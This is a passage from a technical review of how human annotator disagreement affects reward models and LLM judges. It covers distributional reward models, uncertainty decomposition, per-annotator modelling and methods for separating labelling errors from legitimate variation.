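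The researchers had written the new rules themselves, so they may have agreed more because of a shared understanding only partly written into the rules. In a fairer test with online workers on 20 of the texts, alpha was 0.05 among the ten using the old codebook and 0.36 among the twelve using the new one. However, the workers' agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be due to chance.

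Much of the method carries over to reward models, provided the preference data include several labels per pair. The codebook result applies less well, because coders apply someone else's definition, while annotators comparing responses are supposed to express their own preferences. The language models in this study were also given the rules before labelling each text, while a standard reward model has to infer people's preferences from past labels.

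### Consistency on moral and political questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) studied values more directly in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics, and measured how much a model's answers varied within each topic. On their scale, 0 means the answers don't vary and about 0.46 means they reverse completely between supporting and opposing something.

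Large models were fairly consistent, at least as consistent as the people in the study. The models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial, while the gap for GPT-4o was about 17%. The study can't show whether people follow the same pattern, because its 165 participants answered questions only about controversial US topics.

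Like people, chat models were more consistent on some controversial topics than on others. Both were inconsistent on euthanasia and very consistent on women's rights. People's inconsistency averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0 to 0.44 across topics, while Llama 3's averaged 0.19 and ranged from 0 to 0.45. The base version of Llama 3, before training as a chat assistant, ranged only from 0.07 to 0.20. Chat training may have made the model's consistency more uneven, but Moore and colleagues had no access to the training data that might explain why.

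Someone can believe that euthanasia is wrong and also that it should be legal, so variation within a topic isn't always a fault. Answers to paraphrases are better evidence of inconsistency, and on paraphrases too, consistency varied more from topic to topic for people and chat models than for base models. The results also show that individuals needn't waver on a controversial topic. People may disagree with each other about women's rights while each gives consistent answers.

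*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* links changes in moral verdicts only to the models' own uncertainty. Four language models judged 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Verdicts changed most on dilemmas where the model's answers also varied between repeats, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. The model probably favoured one verdict only slightly in those cases. These dilemmas may also divide people, but confirming this would require a comparison with human verdicts.

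### Images that people find ambiguous

Evidence from image recognition gives less support to the idea that models and people falter on the same items. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight models with human labels on two sets of images. Up to ten people labelled the emotion in each photograph of a face, and 51 labelled each small picture of an animal or vehicle. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.41 to 0.55 for faces and 0.24 to 0.35 for animals and vehicles.

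| | Faces | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Both divided | 38.5% | 13.9% |

Singh and Pakrashi are most concerned about the second row, because the models' agreement hides that people saw more than one possibility. But the figure for animals and vehicles is less worrying than it looks, because a single dissenter among 51 people counts as a division. If each person mislabelled 2% of pictures at random, about 64% of pictures would have at least one dissenter, which matches the actual share. Mistakes weren't purely random, since people tended to confuse cats with dogs and deer with horses. Still, most of the models were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 pictures in this row, so their confidence was usually justified.

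Faces are a better comparison for value-laden prompts, because people can reasonably differ about whether someone looks sad or neutral. All eight models still gave the same answer on 46% of the face photographs that people disagreed about. Singh and Pakrashi consider this expected when models are trained on a single label per image, which gives them no information about disagreement.

However, single labels may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models on the full spread of people's ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic text. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was still only about 0.30 to 0.45. Part of the shortfall may be because a handful of ratings gives only a rough measure of how divided people are.

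### Uncertainty and confident contradiction

Nakamura and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a sign that an item is ambiguous. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. Four language models sorted requirements by whether a simple program could check them. A program can check whether a company keeps its logs for two years, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment. Agreement between any two models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 to 0.99 on easy items but 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator.

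Rhodes argues that real ambiguity would make models uncertain but wouldn't push different models in opposite directions, and that each model would still give the same answer after a rewording. Instead, the models gave definite and conflicting answers. GPT-4o judged 41 of the 231 requirements checkable by a program, while Llama 3.1 judged 145 checkable. When Rhodes added neutral wording around the requirements, Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of those that had divided the models and 5% of those that hadn't. GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% and 7%, respectively. The other two models were not clearly less stable on the divisive requirements in this test, but one of them was clearly less stable on those requirements when a language model paraphrased the text.

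The answers were bound to look confident, because the instructions did not allow the models to express doubt. A person who leans only slightly towards "yes" and has to choose will also give a definite answer.

The contradictions also follow a pattern. GPT-4o judged 41 requirements checkable, and 39 of them were among the 145 that Llama judged checkable, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The two models seem to have largely agreed about which requirements were most checkable but disagreed about how checkable a requirement had to be to count, as people might on a question of degree. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain everything, though, because Llama was the stricter model on rules for an AI agent that handles credit.

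Changes after rewording also don't show whether people find an item ambiguous or the model merely understands it poorly, because rewording can easily push any item near the model's dividing line across it. Telling the two apart requires labels from several people, and Rhodes has labels from only one person, for 53 rules. Rhodes concedes that some requirements have no definite answer, but argues that a single model's confident label is worthless in those cases too.

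Rhodes also tried more detailed instructions, which cut the share of AI Act requirements on which the models disagreed from 65% to 34%. But across both sets of regulations, on the 71 requirements where the new instructions made the models unanimous, their shared answer was right only 57.7% of the time, while always answering "checkable" would have been right 74.6% of the time. Using different worked examples raised accuracy to 75.9% on the requirements that those examples settled. These accuracy figures are approximate because a language model supplied the reference answers. Still, they show that clearer rules can make annotators agree without making them right, which may also have happened in the codebook experiment, where alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

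Rhodes's argument is harder to apply to reward models trained on majority labels, because ordinary disagreement among people can lead these models to confidently rank the same responses in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and two developers each ask three annotators and keep only the majority's choice. Each panel chooses A about 65% of the time, so the two panels choose different winners about 46% of the time. If each developer's reward model fits its labels closely, the two models will confidently prefer opposite responses on nearly half of such pairs, even though every annotator was careful and both models learned their labels.

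This can't explain why models that fit the same labels contradict each other. It also can't explain why one model would reverse a wide margin after a rewording, unless the training data contained similar prompts with opposite winners.

A model's confidence also depends on how researchers obtain its judgment. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely language models spread probability across the possible scores. When GPT-4o rated responses individually, asking it to reason first reduced the average standard deviation of this distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers were worse at predicting how people divide. *Arbiters of Ambivalence*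 (2025) found that models that compared two answers gave firmer judgments on ambiguous questions than models that judged one answer at a time, and were further from the spread of human labels.

### The same comparison for reward models

No published study appears to test whether trained reward models flip most often on the pairs that divide people. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) provides part of the method for such a study by treating reward models as annotators and converting their scores into votes, which researchers can compare with human votes. The closest result on preference data comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested language models instructed to act as judges. The spread of the judges' scores had little or no correlation with human disagreement on HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons.

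The data for a direct test already exist. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which all have several labels per pair, and researchers could reword those pairs and count the flips. The political texts suggest that flips would cluster on divisive pairs, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward models' margins were no smaller on strongly divided pairs than on others, which suggests that the flips might not cluster there.

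## Reward models that predict disagreement

Because small margins don't reliably show which pairs people disagree about, some researchers have developed distributional reward models, which predict a spread of human judgments instead of a single score. Some versions also estimate how uncertain those predictions are. If both estimates were reliable, a developer could check whether a doubtful ranking came from divided opinion or from gaps in what the model had learned, but in practice the two are hard to separate.

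### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Collecting more data of the same kind would reduce epistemic uncertainty but wouldn't remove aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, because of aleatoric uncertainty. If the coin is bent, they also have epistemic uncertainty about its odds, which they could reduce by tossing it many times.

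For preference pairs, aleatoric uncertainty resembles label disagreement and epistemic uncertainty resembles a model flaw, but neither match is exact. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from careless clicks and changes of mind as well as conflicting values. It also depends on the model's inputs. If half of users always want short answers and half always want long ones, a model given only the prompt can do no better than chance, but a model also given the user's identity could predict every choice.

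Epistemic uncertainty misses many flaws. A reward model that overrates length is wrong without being uncertain, and more copies trained on the same data are likely to share the bias. Comparing only Llama-based models would also miss the preference for "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues traced to the underlying language model.

### Ensembles and predicted variances

Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that start training from different random settings. The members should agree where the training data settle the answer and diverge where they don't. Let p be the probability that one member gives to A winning, and count the label as 1 if A wins and 0 if B does. The variance of the label then has two parts:

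total variance = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Two ensembles can both give A an average chance of 50% for different reasons:

| Members' predictions for A | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half say 95%, half say 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, points out that measuring an ensemble's disagreement in raw scores can overstate its uncertainty. Adding a constant to every score changes no preference, so two members could score everything five points apart and still agree on every pair. To prevent such offsets, the researchers add a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

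They compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, one of which randomly switches off parts of a single model. No method was best in every case, and the choice of method made less difference than starting from a language model that a developer had already tuned as a reward model. The tests used RewardBench, which has only one label per pair of responses, so they can't show whether any of the estimates correspond to disagreement among people.

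A model can learn to predict a variance as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) added an output layer that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness. They summed the predicted variances to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three copies of the model and took the largest gap between their scores.

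For a rating R, the training loss is, apart from a constant:

loss = log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

Averaged over many ratings, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. Suppose half of the annotators give a response 1, half give it 5, and the model predicts a mean of 3. The best σ is 2. If everyone gives it 5 and the model still predicts 3, the best σ is also 2. In the second case, training also pushes the mean toward 5, but if the model can't learn what makes the response good, it can lower the loss only by raising the variance. The predicted variance therefore reflects both the model's errors and the annotators' disagreements.

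Lou and colleagues compared ordinary requests with multiplication problems such as 713 × 4104, which they chose because language models are poor at arithmetic. The three answers they list are all correct, so careful annotators would have no reason to disagree. Yet the predicted variance and the gap between the copies were both much larger for the multiplication problems. The training data may have contributed, because HelpSteer2's developers had published only combined ratings, which don't show where annotators disagreed about the same response.

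Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to distinguish, and they treat either as a reason to distrust a score. This works well enough for training chatbots. Without a penalty for uncertainty, their chatbot beat its starting version 60.2% of the time according to a GPT-4 judge, and penalising responses with uncertain scores raised that rate. But a developer can't use the method to decide whether to collect better labels or build a better model.

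They also trained a version that draws a score at random from the predicted distribution and is penalised by the squared distance between that score and the rating. The average penalty is (μ − R)² + σ², which falls as σ shrinks, so training reduced the predicted spread almost to nothing. This version scored 92.9% on RewardBench, compared with 91.7% for the version that kept a realistic spread. A high score on a test with one label per pair therefore doesn't show that a model represents disagreement.

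### How the split depends on the assumed model

An appendix to *RewardUQ* shows that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the statistical model researchers assume. In the Bradley–Terry model, each response has one true reward, and all the randomness is in how people choose between responses. Any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic by definition, even if people disagree strongly. Other researchers assume that the reward also varies, following a normal distribution, which makes part of the uncertainty about it aleatoric.

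Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split with a margin of 0.41. The alternative could fit it equally well with an average margin of 1 and normally distributed noise in the difference (standard deviation about 3.6), because the noise pulls the predicted split towards 50%. Under Bradley–Terry, A is slightly better and choices are a little random, whereas under the alternative, A is considerably better on average but people value the responses very differently.

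The size of a reward's aleatoric estimate is therefore not evidence of whether people agree. To find out whether the estimates track disagreement, researchers have to compare them with several people's labels for the same pair, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### A mean and a variance for each response

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that gives response A a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², and does the same for B. One person's reaction to each response is a draw from its distribution, and the preference depends on the difference between the two draws, which is also normal:

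r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's reactions to the two responses. Someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, so the difference between the two reactions varies less. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

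They then convert differences into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B with the signs reversed. The area under the curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of annotators who give that label, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the actual ones. When the means are equal and ρ is 0, the predictions are:

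| σ of each response | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 0.01% | 8% | 84% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 14% | 22% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 36% |

A single-score model would give all three pairs a margin of 0. The variances distinguish a pair that few people care about from one that divides people into opposing camps.

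But a normal distribution has only one peak, so the model still can't fit some patterns of disagreement. When the means are equal, it always predicts at least as many ties as slight preferences for A. It can't reproduce the labels for a pair where six people slightly prefer A, six slightly prefer B and nobody calls a tie.

A model of disagreement also has to represent how reactions to two answers correlate. When people disagree about length but agree about which of two long answers is better, their reactions to the two answers rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues' model doesn't predict such correlations for new responses, so it could flag two almost identical answers about abortion as divisive because each one divides readers, even though most people would call the pair a tie.

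HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, which allowed a second approach. A classification model predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues rank responses by average predicted rating. To find divisive responses, they multiply the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. This product is highest, at 0.25, when half of the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5. The model can represent two opposing groups, but the product misses milder splits, since a response that half of people rate 2 and half rate 4 scores zero.

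### How well the models find divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model could identify the pairs where annotators had significant preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the same metric as the ROC AUC used for toxicity classifiers, where random guessing scores 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a smaller margin between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

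| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, single score | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nvidia, single score | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
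| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model detects disagreement better than the single-score models and predicts preferences equally well. The classification model detects disagreement best on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy is about two points lower. The text therefore contains some information about disagreement that the single-score models did not use.

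Detection is still weak. If the model's scores for strongly divided pairs and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.615 means that about 20% of the pairs in the top-scoring tenth would be strongly divided, compared with about 11% of all MultiPref pairs. More than four-fifths of the strongly divided pairs would fall outside that tenth. The test set also had only 500 pairs, of which about 55 would be strongly divided, so the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.08.

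If we reverse the rule and use large margins to predict strong division, the single-score Nvidia model's AUROC on MultiPref changes from 0.400 to 0.600. This is nearly as good as the new model's result from combining means and variances. The comparison favors the Nvidia model because we chose the direction after seeing the results, but it suggests that pairs are divisive partly because their responses differ noticeably.

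Weak detection can be useful when a person checks the results. Zhang and colleagues used the classification model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers to real requests, and read the 50 it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused. In all 21 cases, WildBench's judge had favoured the chatbot that complied. Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability. They did not report reading 50 randomly chosen prompts, so we don't know how much the ranking helped.

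Detection is harder to justify as an automatic filter on training data. At this level of accuracy, most of the pairs it removed would not be strongly divided, and it would miss most of the pairs that are.

### Why comparisons may not identify the variance

The earlier mean-and-variance method in the table learned only from which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. Fang and colleagues explain why that information may be insufficient. If people's reactions to the two responses are independent, then:

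P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change any of the probabilities, and neither does adding the same constant to every mean. For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 92%, as do means of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

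One multiplier for the whole dataset would do little harm, because it wouldn't change which response has the largest variance. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts without affecting any comparison. With two responses per prompt, it is also impossible to tell from the votes whether an even split comes from similar means or from large variances. A language model tends to treat similar texts alike, which narrows the possibilities in practice but doesn't guarantee the right one.

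The labels that Zhang and colleagues used solve part of the problem. Many ties imply a small variance, and significant preferences on both sides imply a large one, so the fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 set the scale. But the labels determine only the variance of the difference, not how much of it comes from each response.

Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are labels recording whether a single response exceeds a low quality threshold, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgments above each threshold, then:

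σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Two anchors are enough to find the mean and standard deviation, and the method recovered both in simulations with known answers.

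In the experiments with real preference data, the anchors came from AI systems. A Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek models scored every response, and Fang and colleagues put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% |
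| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance, Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Mean and variance, DeepSeek anchors | 80.7% to 83.1% | 60.5% to 61.0% |
| Skywork model that supplied the anchors | 93.1% | 66.5% |

The anchors helped on RewardBench but made almost no difference on PPE Preference. When trained on HelpSteer2, models with anchors scored 87.6% to 88.8% on RewardBench, and the model without them scored 88.2%.

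The gains may come from the extra information in the Skywork model's labels rather than from better estimates of variance. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its labels contain much information about which responses are better, and any model trained on them might improve. Fang and colleagues did not test this by training a Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels.

The proof also assumes that the anchors and the preferences reflect the same human reactions. If an AI system gives each response a single score, that score doesn't show how people differ over the response. A large variance learned from such anchors may only mean that the AI system's score was hard to predict from the text. Anchors from several people per response would fit the theory better. Fang and colleagues also discarded evenly split pairs, and their experiments on real data did not test whether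 the predicted variances identify divisive pairs.

They did find the variances useful in best-of-N sampling, where they ranked responses by a low percentile of each response's distribution instead of by its mean. At the tenth percentile, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores 0.08, and one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.74, so the second is chosen. Lower percentiles led to choices that another reward model scored higher. On a value-laden prompt, the same rule would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that many people love and some dislike. A developer may want that, but choosing it is a value judgement as well as a correction for noise.

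### Modelling individual annotators

Another option is to predict each annotator's label and see how far the predictions differ. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) does this with a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator. On 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, taking the majority of the predicted labels gave an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. F1 combines how many of the hateful posts a model finds with how many of the posts it flags are hateful. Training took only about 9% longer than for the majority-label model.

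The spread of the predicted labels also followed annotators' disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a single model's uncertainty did. But a spread can also come from the model's errors, even when annotators agree. All the annotators who saw "I am beginning to think being straight is misconduct" labelled it not hateful, while 56% of the output layers classified it as hateful.

The method needs many labels from each person. In a second dataset, about emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training examples. The model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions there. Without those 29 people, it did better on four. MultiPref's 227 annotators gave about 40,000 labels, or about 176 each, so separate output layers would probably work poorly there.

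Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, reduced this problem by borrowing a technique from film recommendation. Their model combines representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It can use what it learns from one annotator to make predictions about similar people. They trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators.

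On held-out comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A model that made the same prediction for everyone was off by 0.90, and a version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The average error for Black annotators fell the most, from 1.12 to 0.65.

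Knowing who is rating a comment improved predictions. That could not happen if people differed only through random slips, so part of the disagreement must be consistent from one comment to the next. The consistent part doesn't have to come from values, because someone who gives every comment a high toxicity rating is also easy to predict. Gordon and colleagues did not separate this general strictness from differences over particular kinds of comment.

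Their system leaves the final decision to a jury that the developer specifies, for example six men and six women. It repeatedly draws matching annotators from the data, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows how much a decision depends on who makes it. A developer could build the same kind of model for preference pairs if the data identify each annotator.

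### Giving the model a user's values

A reward model can also receive a description of the user along with the prompt. Jia and colleagues' model did very well when given reasons for preferring one response, but those reasons were written with both responses in view. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, avoided this by creating the user descriptions first. They combined 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm or cold and concise or verbose. For each of 24 prompts, GPT-4o then wrote responses that took opposite positions, for example on immigration, in each style.

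The best of six models chose the right response about 75% of the time when it had the user's full profile, which contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. Without a profile, the same model scored 42%. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99% by design, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only prompts and responses on which GPT-4.1 made the right choice every time under those conditions.

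The user's profile determines the right answer here, so disagreement among annotators can't explain the errors. The 25-point shortfall comes from the models failing to find and apply the relevant statements. Reward models can therefore perform poorly on value-laden prompts even when the labels are perfectly consistent. However, these users are invented, and real users don't always choose the answer that their stated values imply.

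Without a profile, the models tended to favour secular positions over traditional ones. When one response matched a user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the instructions did not say which should take priority, all six models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. This preference remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the length of the list of values doesn't explain it.

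### Whether these models flip less often

None of these papers counts flips under rewording. A model that fits the labels better is not necessarily more stable, because predicted variance measures how much people disagree about a fixed text, while flips depend on how much a reward model's scores change when the wording changes.

The mean-and-variance model ranks responses by their means alone, so rewording could reverse its rankings as easily as it reverses those of a single-score model. A developer could prevent reversals on pairs that the model predicts to be divisive by refusing to rank them. But in Zhang and colleagues' single-score models, the smallest margins were on pairs that annotators agreed were tied, not on strongly divided pairs. If distributional models behave similarly, refusing to rank pairs with small margins would prevent more reversals than refusing to rank divisive ones.

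Ensembles are more likely to reduce flips, because averaging partly cancels shifts that differ between members. In the earlier illustration, a 62:38 split with a margin of 0.5 and shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 had a 16% chance of a flip. Averaging four members with independent shifts would halve the standard deviation and cut the chance to about 2%. If half of the variance in each member's shifts were common to all four, the chance would be about 10%. The smaller benefit is more realistic, because members built on the same language model and trained on the same data probably have many of the same shifts when the wording changes.

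Information about the user could help by widening margins. An evenly divided pair should have a margin of 0, so its ranking flips half the time. If the user's profile implies a 95% chance of preferring A, the margin should be 2.9, and shifts in the margin with a standard deviation of 1 would reverse the ranking only about 0.2% of the time. But the model could make errors in interpreting the profile, and rewording the profile could also flip the ranking.

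*EVALUESTEER* comes closest to a test because its responses express the same positions in different styles. The models tended to follow style over values, which suggests that restyling a response could often reverse a ranking, even when the model has a description of the user's values. But the users in this benchmark had stated preferences about style, so following those preferences was not necessarily a mistake. It would be a mistake if a ranking changed only because of a paraphrase that the user didn't care about.

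## Methods for telling the explanations apart

A reward model that predicts how people will split doesn't show why they disagree. *Beyond Consensus* groups the sources of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotators. Labels alone don't show which source was responsible, so some researchers ask annotators for their reasons, or for every answer they would accept. Others have annotators discuss the items they disagree about.

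### Annotators who check their own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-round procedure for separating annotation errors from legitimate variation. In the first round, four annotators read 500 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, taken from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They labeled whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments of 1,933 explanations.

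A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accept their own explanation. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator first marked the hypothesis as false because the price in the premise is in cents, not dollars. In the second round, the annotator rejected that explanation, presumably because the premise gives only the lowest price, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

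Alpha for the original labels was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels for which annotators had rejected their own explanations, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. Part of the rise to 0.69 comes from the rule itself, which removes labels that other annotators dispute. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that some of the disagreement was error, although annotators had read each other's reasoning by then and some may have changed their minds. Much of the variation remained, with an average of 1.76 different labels per item before annotators checked their own work and 1.50 afterwards.

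The paper reports that annotators identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). This figure must count every item with at least one rejected explanation, because only 129 labels lost all their support, too few to account for 188 items. By the paper's definition of an error, at most 25.8% of items contain one.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find the errors. Each method ranked 878 combinations of item and label from most to least suspicious:

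| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Labels to which a model gave low probability during training | 24 |
| Labels that the fewest of 100 crowdworkers chose | 35 |
| Labels that the fewest of the four annotators chose | 42 |
| GPT-4, after reading the explanations | 46 |
| Labels with the fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4's advantage over the training-based method may come from the explanations, which the training-based method did not use. The best overall ranking came from counting the four annotators' choices and using the training-based method to break ties.

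The false alarms matter more for preference data. In the rankings by GPT-4 and by human judgments, at least 89 of the top 100 labels were either errors or valid labels on items with several valid answers. A developer who deleted GPT-4's top 100 would discard almost as many valid labels as errors, and those valid labels would come from items where people reasonably differ.

The procedure would need some changes for preference pairs. It could catch an annotator who preferred a response for a safety warning that the response doesn't contain. But an annotator who likes long responses could still accept "it's shorter" as a sensible reason for choosing the shorter one. The second round should therefore ask separately whether the reason is accurate and whether the annotator still shares the preference.

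### Accepting more than one answer

An annotator who would accept either response has to pick one when the form allows only a single choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied this problem in tests of language models that rate other models' outputs (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). They call it rating indeterminacy when one rater could reasonably give an item several ratings. They propose having raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which produces a response set.

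Suppose people decide whether a comment is toxic, and those who find both answers reasonable pick each one half the time. These three populations would give the same forced-choice result:

| Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced to choose: "yes" | Accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 70% |

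Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the instructions give every possible response set its own option. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. For preference pairs, a tie option can serve the same purpose, but only if the instructions define it clearly. Otherwise some raters will use it for responses of equal quality and others for responses that would suit different users.

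The published version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by the response-set standard but the second worst by forced choice.

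However, the human response sets in these experiments are simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed different probabilities that a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range from the language models, which they could test with both forced choices and response sets. On one task about fluent writing, the estimated probability was about 0.1 for one model and 0.53 for another. When the probability assumed for people was low, up to about 0.2 or 0.3, a forced-choice measure that compared the whole spread of ratings worked nearly as well as response sets. The 31% is therefore a worst case that depends on how often people would have accepted both answers.

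Researchers can find out with fairly few ratings. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. This result assumes that people resolve their indecision the same way on every item in a task, which is doubtful for values, since someone might accept a borderline joke but not a borderline medical claim.

Response sets would also show which flips matter. If everyone would accept either response in a pair, a reward model that flips between them does users little harm. Forced choices can't distinguish such a pair from one that divides people into opposing camps.

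### Ranges, context and discussion

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates one person's uncertainty from disagreement between people by having each annotator mark a range of acceptable ratings. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, compared with the overlap expected if they were placed at random.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, and one annotator accepts 0.2 to 0.4 while another accepts 0.3 to 0.5. Half of each range overlaps with the other. Subtracting the overlap expected by chance, roughly 0.2, gives an agreement score of 0.3. If the ranges are 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9, the score is −0.2. The annotators are equally certain in both cases, but they disagree only in the second. On preference pairs, a range from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" would show that the annotator has no firm preference.

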